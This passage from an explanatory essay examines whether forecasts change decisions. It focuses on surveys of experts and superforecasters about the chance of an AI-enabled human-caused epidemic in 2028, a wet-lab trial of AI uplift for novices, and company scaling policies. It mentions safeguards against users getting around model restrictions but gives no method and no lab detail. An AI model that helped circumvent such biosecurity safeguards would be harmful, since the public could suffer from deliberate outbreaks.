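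The founder has an interest in blaming customers rather than the product, and the companies now sell a service that puts forecasts inside broader analysis, a format the founder thinks managers are more likely to use. The account includes no scores and names no clients. It also covers only organisations that had agreed to try forecasting, so any that stayed away because they doubted its accuracy would not appear among the cancellations.

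A former policy adviser at the British Treasury, who now runs an organisation that gives forecasting workshops, described other obstacles. Senior officials often do not know which risks to ask about, and a minister's staff may send back a document as too technical because it contains a raw percentage. The adviser thinks forecasts are most useful when they show that two people in the same meeting hold views 40 percentage points apart, and that a small gain in accuracy matters much less. This is first-hand testimony, but the adviser had failed to get funding for workshops while larger sums went to platforms and research.

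The company founder wants leaders to commit in advance to how a forecast will affect a decision, as the Bangladesh agencies did. This addresses managers' reluctance to give up control by asking them to do so before they know what the forecast will be. But a manager who expects unwelcome forecasts could refuse to commit.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's research on biological weapons is one of the best tests of whether forecasts can affect decisions about catastrophic risk. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which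 AI had particular abilities, and for some in which governments and companies had added safeguards. The table shows some of the experts' medians.

| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

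The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from getting around their models' restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

These forecasts inform a decision more directly than a single probability of catastrophe would, because they estimate how much a policy would help. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would save 850 lives a year in expectation if each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people. But the forecasts don't estimate how far deaths might exceed 100,000. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by a co-author of the institute's study, estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, and puts the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly two million deaths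 per epidemic. At that size, the same safeguards would save about 17,000 lives a year, so a government might need a better estimate of severity more than a better estimate of probability.

The experts' figures are also hard to reconcile. Their median estimate of the risk is 1.25% if half of non-experts can make influenza and 1.5% if AI does well on a test, even though the first scenario sounds more dangerous. The difference is probably too small to mean much.

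The forecasts of when AI would gain these abilities were badly wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had planned its safeguards around the experts' dates would have been about five years late.

To test the practical effect of such abilities, the non-profit Active Site later gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models available in the summer of 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report how well 77 superforecasters and experts predicted the results.

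| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Superforecasters came closest, though the samples were small. AI models have improved a good deal since, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

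After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also given estimates for other possible results, with a median of 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

Comparing the two surveys raises a doubt about such conditional forecasts. Experts in the first survey said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the second survey, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. The second survey had a different mix of people and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests that a government should not assume forecasters will raise their estimates as far as an earlier panel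 said they would.

There is little public evidence that this work changed any policy. The institute's chief executive believes its work on biological risk has affected important decisions, and mentions AI companies' scaling policies, which set out what safeguards a company will add as its models become more capable. But the institute's public accounts of the research do not name a company or government that adopted, dropped or changed a safeguard because of it. Citations in policy reports show that people have read the forecasts. To show an effect, a company would have to disclose what it had planned before it saw the forecasts and what it did afterwards.

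A scaling policy can work like the flood trigger in Bangladesh. A company that had agreed to add safeguards as soon as a model matched the virologists on the test could have acted in April 2025, even if it had believed the experts' forecast of 2030 or later. It would have needed to know whether passing the test made an epidemic much more likely, but not when a model would pass. The laboratory trial suggests that the models of 2025 may not have made an epidemic much more likely, in which case the safeguards would have come early. Whether that would have been a serious mistake depends on what the safeguards would have stopped legitimate researchers from doing, which neither survey covered.
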